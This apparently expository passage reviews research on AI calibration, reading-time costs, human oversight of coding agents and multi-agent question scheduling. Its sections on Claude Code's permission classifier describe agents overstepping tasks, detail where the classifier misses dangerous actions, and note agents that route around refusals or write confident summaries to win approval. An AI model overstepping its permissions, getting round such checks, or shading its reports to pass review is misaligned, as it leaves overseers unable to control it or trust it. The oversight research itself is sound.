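| Trivia, human readers | 59.6%, 0.40 | 57.4%, 0.16 | 60.1%, 0.12 |
| Science exams, simulated reader | 56.1%, 0.44 | 54.9%, 0.31 | 56.9%, 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions, simulated reader | 38.0%, 0.62 | 38.5%, 0.39 | 38.9%, 0.34 |
| Biographies, automatic check | 39.9%, 0.60 | 44.5%, 0.30 | 46.8%, 0.27 |

The model trained for accuracy stated everything as fact, so its calibration error is roughly its error rate, and any sensible hedging would have reduced it. Comparing the second and third columns is a better test of the reward. The reward clearly helped with the simulated reader, but its benefit is less certain with people, where the margins of error overlap. The final model was trained only on trivia. It was still better calibrated than the others on unfamiliar subjects, though much less so than on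 trivia.

Good calibration also didn't require much knowledge. When GPT-4 wrote ordinary paragraphs, it led the simulated reader to the right trivia answer 78 percent of the time, but its calibration error was 0.22, twice that of the small model.

The models were more accurate on biographies partly because they were vaguer. Band and colleagues note that the models made more true but imprecise claims, which can improve the score without telling the reader much.

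The people in the trivia test judged 1,008 examples. They were told to ignore their own knowledge and take each paragraph literally, so the test measures whether people can extract the model's confidence from its text, not whether they would make better decisions. Most of the confidence statements were percentages, which are easy to extract.

### Later methods

Some later researchers removed the reader from training. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, and rewarded scores that agreed with a fact-checking model. On biographies, the scores had a mean squared error of 0.085, compared with 0.200 for a leading method that samples many answers, and LoVeC was about 20 times faster. Software can easily filter sentences by score, but the reward gives every score's accuracy equal weight, whether or not the sentence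 helps anyone answer a question.

Band and colleagues' method requires retraining the model, which outsiders can't do with most commercial systems. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead rewrites the finished answer so that its wording matches a separate estimate of confidence.

Calibration can also worsen over the course of a long text, which a single score for the whole text would hide. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tracked calibration through long answers and found that the error in one common confidence measure, based on word probabilities, rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to above 0.5 near the end. Some standard corrections removed most of the error in the later parts.

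Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) also use a simulated reader, but make it more realistic. Their paper, *KnowledgeGain*, scores science news by how many more questions people answer correctly after reading it. Language models answer too well to stand in for human readers, so the simulated reader has to write down what it remembers and answer from that alone, with the option of answering "I don't know." In a test, people answered 88 percent of questions correctly after reading articles from a model trained using the simulated reader, compared with 86 percent for the strongest alternative. The simulated reader was much less reliable at predicting which topics people would learn most about.

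*Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (Huang, Wang and Chen, 2025) scored market reports by the trades that people and AI agents made after reading them. Neither people nor agents consistently beat random trading when they had only summaries. This is weak evidence against short reports, because markets are hard to beat with any text, but the study measures decisions directly.

### Putting a price on reading time

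A reward that covers many possible questions favors longer texts, because a paragraph can help with many questions and a single percentage with only one. For an ideal reader, the expected logarithmic score is minus the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading, and extra text can't increase that uncertainty on average. *From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025) rewards coverage even more directly, by scoring a text on the share of a list of questions that a model can answer from it.

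Band and colleagues tested each paragraph with only one question, which the request almost revealed. A single sentence of probabilities would have earned the full reward. The trained model's paragraph about the boy in the barrel gives *Treasure Island* a 75 percent chance in its second sentence, then continues for three more. It ends, "I am certain this classic tale has become beloved by generations of readers." The reward doesn't discourage such sentences, because it doesn't account for the reader's time.

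A reward with a price would be

net score = sum over questions k of wₖ × E[log₂ f(xₖ, z)_yₖ] − c × T(z)

where wₖ is the probability that question k will arise, T(z) is the reading time in seconds, and c is the number of bits that a second of reading must earn to be worthwhile.

Suppose an AI has written one paragraph on whether a database migration will fail, and could add a second on other yes-or-no questions, such as whether customers will have to log in again. Without the second paragraph, the reader can only give each answer a 50 percent chance, which scores −1 bit. With it, the reader can make calibrated forecasts of 90 or 10 percent, for an expected score of −0.47 bits. If each question has an 80 percent chance of arising, the paragraph adds an expected 0.8 × 0.53, or 0.42 bits, for each question it covers. If the paragraph takes 30 seconds to read and c is 0.05 bits per second, the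 reading time subtracts 1.5 bits.

| Likely questions covered | Gain in bits | Net of reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | −1.08 |
| 3 | 1.27 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2.12 | 0.62 |

The second paragraph is worth reading for someone with four or five likely questions, but not for someone with one.

The experiment by Soós and colleagues gives a rough idea of how quickly the gains shrink. Thirty students read posts on X, abstracts or news articles about research, then answered six questions on each topic.

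| Text | Reading time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Post or thread | 36 seconds | 49% |
| Abstract | 92 seconds | 75% |
| News article | 168 seconds | 80% |

Reading an abstract instead of a post adds 28 percentage points per extra minute, while reading an article instead of an abstract adds 4. The posts, abstracts and articles were different texts, not one text at different lengths, and the difference in learning between articles and abstracts was not statistically significant. Soós and colleagues consider the articles' extra reading time justified, but that depends on what else the students could have done with that time.

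Some training methods penalize long answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies no penalty up to a set length, then one that rises steadily to a maximum. This discourages padding, but the set length is the same whether the reader has one question or ten.

### When a long account is worth reading

**Unknown or several decisions.** In *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), four language models wrote notes of up to 32 words on reading-test passages without seeing the question, then answered it from their notes. They were right on 58 to 71 percent of 240 passages. Some mistakes may have come from poor reading, but a note that short has to leave out most of what a question might be about. If the writer knows the question, 32 words may be enough.

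High stakes can justify a longer answer because a better forecast is worth more when more depends on it, while the reading time stays the same. If the one question in the migration example mattered four times as much, the gain from the second paragraph would be 1.70 bits, enough to make it worth reading for that question alone.

A long account written once can serve many readers, but each of them still has to spend time reading it. If five people have one question each, each spends time worth 1.5 bits to gain 0.42 bits, so a paragraph that is worth reading for one person with all five questions isn't worth reading for any of them. If headings let each person go straight to the six seconds of text they need, the time they spend is worth only 0.3 bits and reading becomes worthwhile.

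Readers sometimes need to check an AI's reasons, and a percentage doesn't show which evidence the AI used or what it assumed. Someone who knows that an assumption is false can correct the conclusion only if the answer states that assumption. This benefit depends on readers checking the reasons, and experiments suggest that readers are often persuaded by them instead.

### How length affects confidence and accuracy

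*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 179 people estimated the chance that AI answers of different lengths were right. The shortest, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Short explanations had typical lengths of 24 to 34 words, and long ones 64 to 115.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, people would rate the right answer higher 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with the 9-word statements, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Using the models' own probabilities, the figure was about 75 percent or more. People's estimates improved when the stated confidence matched the model's probability, but the answers they chose themselves on the multiple-choice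 questions were no more accurate.

Very short explanations may also be hard to check. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge AI reasoning of 42 to 150 words. The professionals rejected an estimated 25 percent of wrong answers when the text was short, 54 percent when it was of medium length and 31 percent when it was long. But only seven of the answers were wrong, two or three at each length, and some mistakes may have been easier to spot than others, so the experiment is too small to establish an ideal length.

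Including an argument in an answer may matter more than the argument's length. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people judge job candidates with advice from an AI. In half of the rounds, participants knew how well the candidate's personality fitted the job, and knew that the AI lacked this information.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI when they knew more | Accuracy gained from knowing more |
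|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Even brief reasoning led people to rely less on information that only they had, so shortening an explanation may save time without making it less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the length of a chatbot's answers likewise did not predict how much people's confidence changed, although longer and shorter answers also differed in other ways.

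*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that each extra 100 words from an AI tutor was associated with about 20 percent lower odds that the student then showed understanding, while concrete elaboration was associated with higher odds. The study did not assign answer lengths at random, so confused students may have received longer answers.

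### A short statement with the detail underneath

A layered report begins with a short statement and lets readers open more detail. It suits readers with different questions because each can read only the detail relevant to theirs. But readers have to decide whether to open the detail before they know what it contains.

The evidence is mixed on whether readers look past the top layer when it matters. In the experiment with medical questions, people searched the web more often when the AI was wrong, but still on only a third of those questions. Most of Serra-Garcia's readers never clicked past the research summary. So designers should expect most readers to see only the top layer.

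A general warning in a long answer does little to help readers forecast well. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people considered using language models for health information. Descriptions of the risks lowered people's trust in the models but did not make them more confident about when to rely on the models.

The top layer has to include any information that would change the reader's decision. Suppose reader A of the software example, whose threshold is 9 percent, reads there that a change is 4 percent likely to be faulty. That figure is an average, and A would learn only from the second page that the probability is 31 percent for the one team in ten with an old version of the database and 1 percent for everyone else. If A has the old version, the expected loss is 31 from shipping the change and 6.9 from holding it back, so shipping it because A missed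 the second page adds 24.1 to the expected loss.

Averaged over all ten teams, that loss is 2.41. If opening the second page takes effort worth 3, no team has a good reason to open it, because none can tell from the first page whether the second concerns them. The first page could instead read, "4 percent likely to be faulty overall, but 31 percent with the old database." A would then hold the change without opening the second page. Even "the risk depends on your database version" would give the right team enough reason to open it.

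The detail should make the claim easy to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers using either the full source document, its most relevant passages, or an explanation from a language model. The shorter aids did not make people less accurate overall, but those who got the explanation trusted the AI considerably more than those who got the document or the passages. Relevant passages therefore seem the better default for the second layer, because they save reading time without adding another argument for the AI's answer.

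## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent that needs permission stops work until somebody answers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users before it ran most commands or changed files. Each request was an *escalation*, which passes a decision to a person, and a day's work could involve hundreds. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The check allows most actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

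### What the appearance of a prompt tells the user

Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 actions are dangerous. If a prompt appears before every action, seeing one leaves the user's estimate of the danger at 1 percent, so the mutual information between the prompt's appearance and the danger is zero. If prompts appeared before only 40 of the actions and 9 of those were dangerous, a user who saw a prompt could infer, before reading it, that the action had a 22.5 percent chance of being dangerous.

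The text of a prompt can still be informative because it shows the command. But the user has to read and understand that command, and after hundreds of harmless ones, they have little reason to expect the next to be different. People then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented to them. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because if 1 percent of actions are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people do object when they have something they can judge. Other differences between plans and commands may also contribute, since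 a plan arrives once, before the work starts, and a user may reject it simply because they prefer another approach.

Many users had also stopped answering prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

### People and the check on the same dangerous commands

To find out whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6 percent), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

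The table shows how the two sets of decisions overlapped. The 137 and the 110 follow from Anthropic's other figures by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers added very little to the check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so blocking every command that the testers refused or the check flagged would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

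People also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but if the position of the planted command wasn't random, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results to explain a change to the product. The testers' own work was also not at risk, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete theirs. The study therefore gives better evidence of a large gap between people and the check than of how often developers catch dangerous commands in practice.

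In an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading recent bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these seven actions. They may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers because the prompts described each action in plain language and unwanted actions were common.

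For another group in the experiment, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and sent the remaining ten actions to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Unwanted actions then made up 70 percent of the prompts instead of 39 percent, but people blocked only 53.9 percent of them. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful, though the session was short and gave them little time to get tired. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help, since most let the assistant call the airport, which they had not asked it to do.

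A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow," "ask" or "never," and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most decisions during the session, when they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. Overall, this group blocked about 40 percent of unwanted actions.

Habits may also change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period. But the study did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code,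 so reviewers may have approved more of it because it got better.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61 percent said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the others. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

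### How the automated check works

Claude Code checks some actions more thoroughly than others. According to Anthropic, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately. Edits inside the project also go ahead immediately, because a developer can inspect and undo them later. A separate model, the classifier, examines most other actions. It first gives a quick yes or no and is set to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons about the same evidence before making a final decision.

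| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, and the second from 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases.

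In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't necessarily give permission to overwrite its history. The user knows what the request meant, so asking them could make the check more accurate in such cases.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to another attempt without requiring the user's attention. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

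Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This supports the check but is weaker evidence than the results with planted commands, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

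### An illustration with 1,000 actions

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 actions are dangerous, spread evenly among the rest, and that a filter sends 40 actions to a person and catches 89 percent of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's check did. The 40 then include, on average, 8.9 dangerous actions and 31.1 harmless ones. Suppose also that the person stops 17 percent of the dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5 percent after that. The catch rates are Anthropic's, but the number of dangerous actions and the number of actions the filter sends are invented.

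| Procedure | Prompts | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews all 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| A person reviews the 40 from the filter | 40 | 1.5 |
| The system blocks all 40 | 0 | 8.9 |

Filtering cuts the prompts by 96 percent and more than doubles the number of dangerous actions stopped. The increase in dangerous actions stopped depends entirely on people becoming fatigued as they see more prompts. If they stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous actions regardless of how many prompts they had seen, full review would stop 1.4 and filtered review would stop 1.2.

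Most of the protection disappears when the person can approve what the filter has caught. Even if people refused 60 percent of the dangerous actions, about as often as in Yan's experiment, filtered review would stop only 5.3 of them. Blocking all 40 flagged actions would stop more dangerous ones but also hold up 31 harmless ones. After the filter, a person is therefore most useful for releasing harmless actions when the agent can't find another way, so "blocked unless you approve" is a safer default than a prompt that encourages quick approval.

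### A reviewer who gets tired

How much to escalate depends on how quickly the reviewer tires. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first C reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review until reliability reaches 20 percent. After ℓ reviews, reliability is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, most of them deliberately difficult. He labeled the actions by hand, and a language model scored them for risk. The system allows actions below a chosen risk score and escalates the rest. If it escalates too few, dangerous actions go through without review, but reviewers wear out if it escalates too many.

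| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, safety peaks below full escalation. The formula shows why. An extra review early in a session pushes every later review one place further down the reliability curve. If the session is long enough for reliability to reach 0.2, an extra review at reliability r reduces the total reliability of the later reviews by r − 0.2. Let p be the chance that the extra action is dangerous, and q the average chance for the actions reviewed later. The extra review then stops more danger than it lets through only if

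p × r > q × (r − 0.2)

For a fresh reviewer, r is 1, so p must be more than 0.8q. If the other escalated actions have a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, an action with less than a 16 percent chance should go ahead without a prompt. This assumes all dangerous actions are equally harmful. A smaller chance of a much worse outcome could still justify a review.

Turan got these results by running a model on scored actions, without studying human reviewers. The peak follows from the model's assumption that reviewers become less reliable. Anthropic's testers did get worse as prompts accumulated, but even early in a session they stopped only 17 percent of dangerous commands, whereas the model assumes that reviewers start out perfect. The model also leaves out the option of blocking an action without asking anyone, which did best in the illustration.

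### How well a system ranks its own doubtful cases

A filter saves attention only if it correctly identifies the cases that need a person. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), mostly at the company Scale AI, tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 audits of medical records. In one type of audit, the system had to decide whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence as a percentage, and verdicts below a chosen confidence went to a human reviewer.

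Let e be the share of cases that go to the reviewer, a the accuracy of the verdicts accepted without review, and h the reviewer's accuracy. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = (1 − e) × a + e × h

so reaching a given R requires a review share of

e = (R − a) / (h − a)

A system that ranks its cases well sends its mistakes to the reviewer first. This raises a, its accuracy on the remaining cases, and reduces the review needed.

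GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate on the cases used to set the thresholds, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. But to qualify at a reliability of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases, compared with 29.6 percent for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence scores were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Given one of each, its confidence score was higher for the right one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for GPT-5.4.

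Chatrath and colleagues set each threshold to reach 81 percent on one half of the cases, to be reasonably sure of reaching 76 percent on the other half. If cases were sent to the reviewer at random, the formula would give a review share of about 48 percent for either system. Ranking the cases therefore reduced the review share by roughly 9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Sonnet 5. On the second half, about 78 percent of GPT-5.4's verdicts accepted without review were right, compared with 84 percent of Sonnet 5's.

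A model that ranks its cases well by confidence may still need more human review to meet a particular target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen ranked its cases better, but a person had to review 61.9 percent of Qwen's cases and only 33.9 percent of MiniMax's. None of Qwen's available confidence thresholds came close to the target, so the one used sent far more cases to the reviewer than necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values and could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case. Rounding confidence to a few values, as many models do, can therefore add to a reviewer's work.

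Chatrath and colleagues' calculation uses hypothetical reviewers, who are assumed to be right 90 percent of the time however many cases they receive. With the thresholds fixed, Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need 81 percent. If reviewers tire, their accuracy h falls as e rises. This harms a system with a poor ranking in two ways, because it sends reviewers more cases and depends more on their accuracy.

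### Whether people can still oversee the agent

Showing fewer prompts may protect reviewers' attention but weaken the knowledge they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a system takes over routine work, its operators get less practice and lose track of what it is doing, yet they still have to step in when something unusual happens. A developer who has written little code for months and watched none of the current session is poorly prepared to judge a dangerous command.

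Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If AI developers treat approvals as a sign of success, tired reviewers can train agents to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. To keep people capable of oversight, they recommend regular practice without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and planted errors that test whether reviewers are still paying attention. They also suggest letting the agent finish a unit of work and presenting related changes together.

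One reply is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that someone can evaluate a search result before using it, while overseeing an agent means following a plan with many steps as the agent carries it out. Another reply is that the old prompts did little to preserve oversight. A person who approves nearly everything gets little practice in finding mistakes, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even though each one triggered a prompt.

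People may also oversee agents by interrupting them. Wu and colleagues cite records of millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users both auto-approved actions and interrupted the agent more often. In their own survey, respondents most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Developers may be better at noticing these problems than at checking individual commands.

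Neither side has measured how well people oversee coding agents after years of using them. Much of the evidence on lost skills comes from other kinds of automation, other uses of AI or people's own reports. But the critics are right that relying on the check has a weakness. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Claude Code returns to manual approval when the check keeps blocking the agent. Those decisions require the most knowledge of the work, and the person making them may not have looked at it for hours.

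### What a prompt should say

A prompt to such a person has to include the facts that could change the answer, especially what the action will affect and whether anyone can undo it. As in the software example, the decision threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose refusing a harmless action does 10 units of harm and wrongly approving the permanent deletion of customer records does 1,000. The person should then refuse when the chance of danger is above about 1 percent. If a backup reduces the 1,000 to 20, the threshold rises to about 33 percent. A flagged action with a 22 percent chance of being dangerous is therefore worth approving only if there is a backup, even though the command is identical.

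A command alone often doesn't show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the reports, and the paper attributes this habit to excessive and uninformative prompts.

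The prompt should also connect the action to the user's request, because the automated check has trouble deciding what the user agreed to. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Two-thirds of those who answered questions about permissions were less likely to approve an action that didn't fit the task. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing what an action would do and whether it can be undone, and letting users refuse either one action or a whole approach. Otherwise an agent may respond to a refusal by trying to reach the same result another way.

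A prompt that followed these principles might read: "Permanently delete 214 customer records from the live database? There is no backup. You asked me to remove test data, but 9 of these customers placed orders this week." The choices could be "Keep the records," "Delete only the other 205" and "Don't delete anything from this database." The full command and the list of records could appear below for anyone who wants to check them.

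Researchers have not yet tested a prompt like this against an ordinary one. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without a close look. Careful people may do both, so the finding doesn't show that displaying the changes would make others more careful. Researchers could compare the two kinds of prompt directly by planting the same dangerous commands behind each, in long sessions on developers' own projects.

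## Several AI agents asking questions of one person

A developer has two coding agents running. The first is writing a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone to use. The second is setting up a checkout page and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both agents need information rather than permission, and one has to wait while the developer answers the other. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses this example to introduce a model of agents that share one person's attention. The problem grows with the number of agents. As *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out, a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail, but not hundreds.

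### When one question is worth asking

With a single agent, the value of information gives a simple rule. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the agent assign probabilities to what the user might want. It then compares the expected outcome of its best action now with the expected outcome after each possible answer y:

value of a question = Σ P(y) × V(after y) − V(now)

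where V is the expected outcome of the best action. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds a fixed cost per question, and otherwise acts.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the user wants a morning flight and a 40 percent chance that they want an evening one. The right flight is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one nothing. Booking the morning flight now is worth 6 on average, and booking after the user answers is worth 10, so asking adds 4. If the right flight were worth only 1, asking would add 0.4. If interrupting the user takes away 1, the agent should ask only in the first case, although it is equally uncertain in both. A rule such as "ask when less than 80 percent sure" would make it ask both times.

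Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The rule did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives to each condition. It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. In one test with a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule can't do worse on average than asking nothing, so the agent had probably overestimated how much some answers would help.

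Users can also correct a mistake afterwards. If a draft has a 40 percent chance of needing a correction that takes the user 1 unit of effort, writing it without asking takes 0.4 units on average, less than the 0.5 units needed to answer a question. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, count such corrections when they calculate the value of acting. In simulated household tasks where the agent had to ask before it acted, their method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' hidden preferences. An agent trained to ask satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Both methods look only one question ahead, so they can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

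### Searching, working or asking

Assigning the same penalty to every question is too simple when several agents need the same person, because the burden of a question then depends on who else is waiting. In the model by Wang and colleagues, each agent might be buying something for the same manager without knowing the longest delivery time the manager will accept. The agent can look for this limit in past orders, ask the manager, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it, such as comparing prices. The task is complete when the agent has the information and has finished the other work.

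The model keeps track of three things for each task: the units of other work left, the number of failed searches, and whether the question is unasked, waiting or resolved. Time passes in periods, and each period has four steps:

1. A central controller submits new questions without knowing whether the person is available.
2. The person is available with probability a, and can then answer one waiting question.
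3. Each agent searches, does one unit of other work, or waits.
4. The results arrive. An agent whose search has succeeded withdraws its question.

There are also four costs. Each period of delay costs w, which is higher for more urgent tasks. Each search costs c, each question costs κ because it interrupts the person, and each answer costs η because it takes the person's time. A question that the agent withdraws costs κ but not η.

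Let p be the chance that the records contain the information, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

The denominator is the chance that the first k searches all fail. If p and α are both 0.5, the chance of success falls from 0.25 on the first search to 0.167 on the second and 0.10 on the third, because each failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find.

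For an agent with no other work left, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy depends only on the number of failed searches. The agent searches until it reaches one threshold, then asks. While its question waits and the person is unavailable, it keeps searching as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

since a success saves the cost of an answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. With w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the agent stops after four failures.

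If the agent hasn't asked yet, a successful search also avoids interrupting the person. Under the same model, this agent should ask immediately if κ is below about 2.3, after one failed search if κ is 3, after two if κ is 8, and after five if κ is 40. With a question already waiting, it would make one fewer search at κ = 40.

An agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner, even though it can keep busy while it looks for the answer. The table gives the expected total cost when κ = 1, p = 0.5 and a single search is certain to find the information if it exists. The other costs are as before.

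| Other work left | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer, but searching postpones the work. The agent with work to do therefore asks first, which raises from 50 to 75 percent the chance that the person has to answer. The number of questions is thus a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's attention.

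This argument assumes that the agent never has to redo its other work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose work did depend on the missing information. They left out part of the instructions for a set of tasks, then supplied it at different points. On one benchmark, when the missing part was the goal, agents that learned it 10 percent of the way through succeeded in at least one of three attempts 78 percent of the time. The figure was 50 percent for agents that learned the goal 30 percent of the way through, and 40 percent for agents that never learned it.

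Agents often ask after this early window or not at all. In 300 other sessions with incomplete instructions, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 percent of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent. Their questions came, on average, nearly halfway through the task. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### What one answer costs the other agents

Suppose two agents have finished their other work and each needs an answer that only the person can give. Each period of delay reduces the value of the first task by 4 and of the second by 1. The person is available half the time, so the first answer arrives after two periods on average and the second after four.

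| Arrangement | Delay cost, urgent task | Delay cost, other task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate person for each agent | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| One person, urgent task first | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| One person, other task first | 16 | 2 | 18 |

Even in the better order, sharing the person adds 2 to the total. Wang and colleagues call this addition the *pairwise price of shared attention*. In this simple case, it equals the smaller delay cost divided by *a*.

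Ranking the questions by urgency works here, but Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each question by its own task alone is always optimal. Their example has a person who is always available and three tasks with no other work left. Task A has a delay cost of 4 and a 75 percent chance that a search will find the information. For task B the figures are 1 and 10 percent, and for task C they are 0.5 and zero. While the person answers A's question, B's agent searches, and vice versa. The first period costs the same either way, so only the expected cost after it matters:

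| Answered first | Tasks A and B only | Tasks A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 2.04 |
| B | 1.03 | 1.75 |

If A and B are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If C is added, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find the information it needs on its own, leaving the person free to answer C next. A and B are the same in both cases, so no fixed scores for them can give the right order in both.

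Such reversals are rare. In 3,942 randomly generated sets of three tasks, adding the third task changed which order of the other two was better in 2.0 percent of cases, and changed the best decision in 0.8 percent.

### A policy based on pairs

Finding the best policy for many tasks takes too much computation, because the number of possible states multiplies with each task. Wang and colleagues instead solve every task alone and every pair of tasks exactly, then estimate the cost of the whole set as

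sum of the costs of each task alone + sum of the pairwise prices

In each period, the *Pairwise Coordination Policy* chooses the combination of questions, searches and work with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future costs. The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. If no search can succeed, its cost is at most twice the optimum, but there is no such general guarantee while searches may still succeed.

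The policy was close to optimal in tests on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks.

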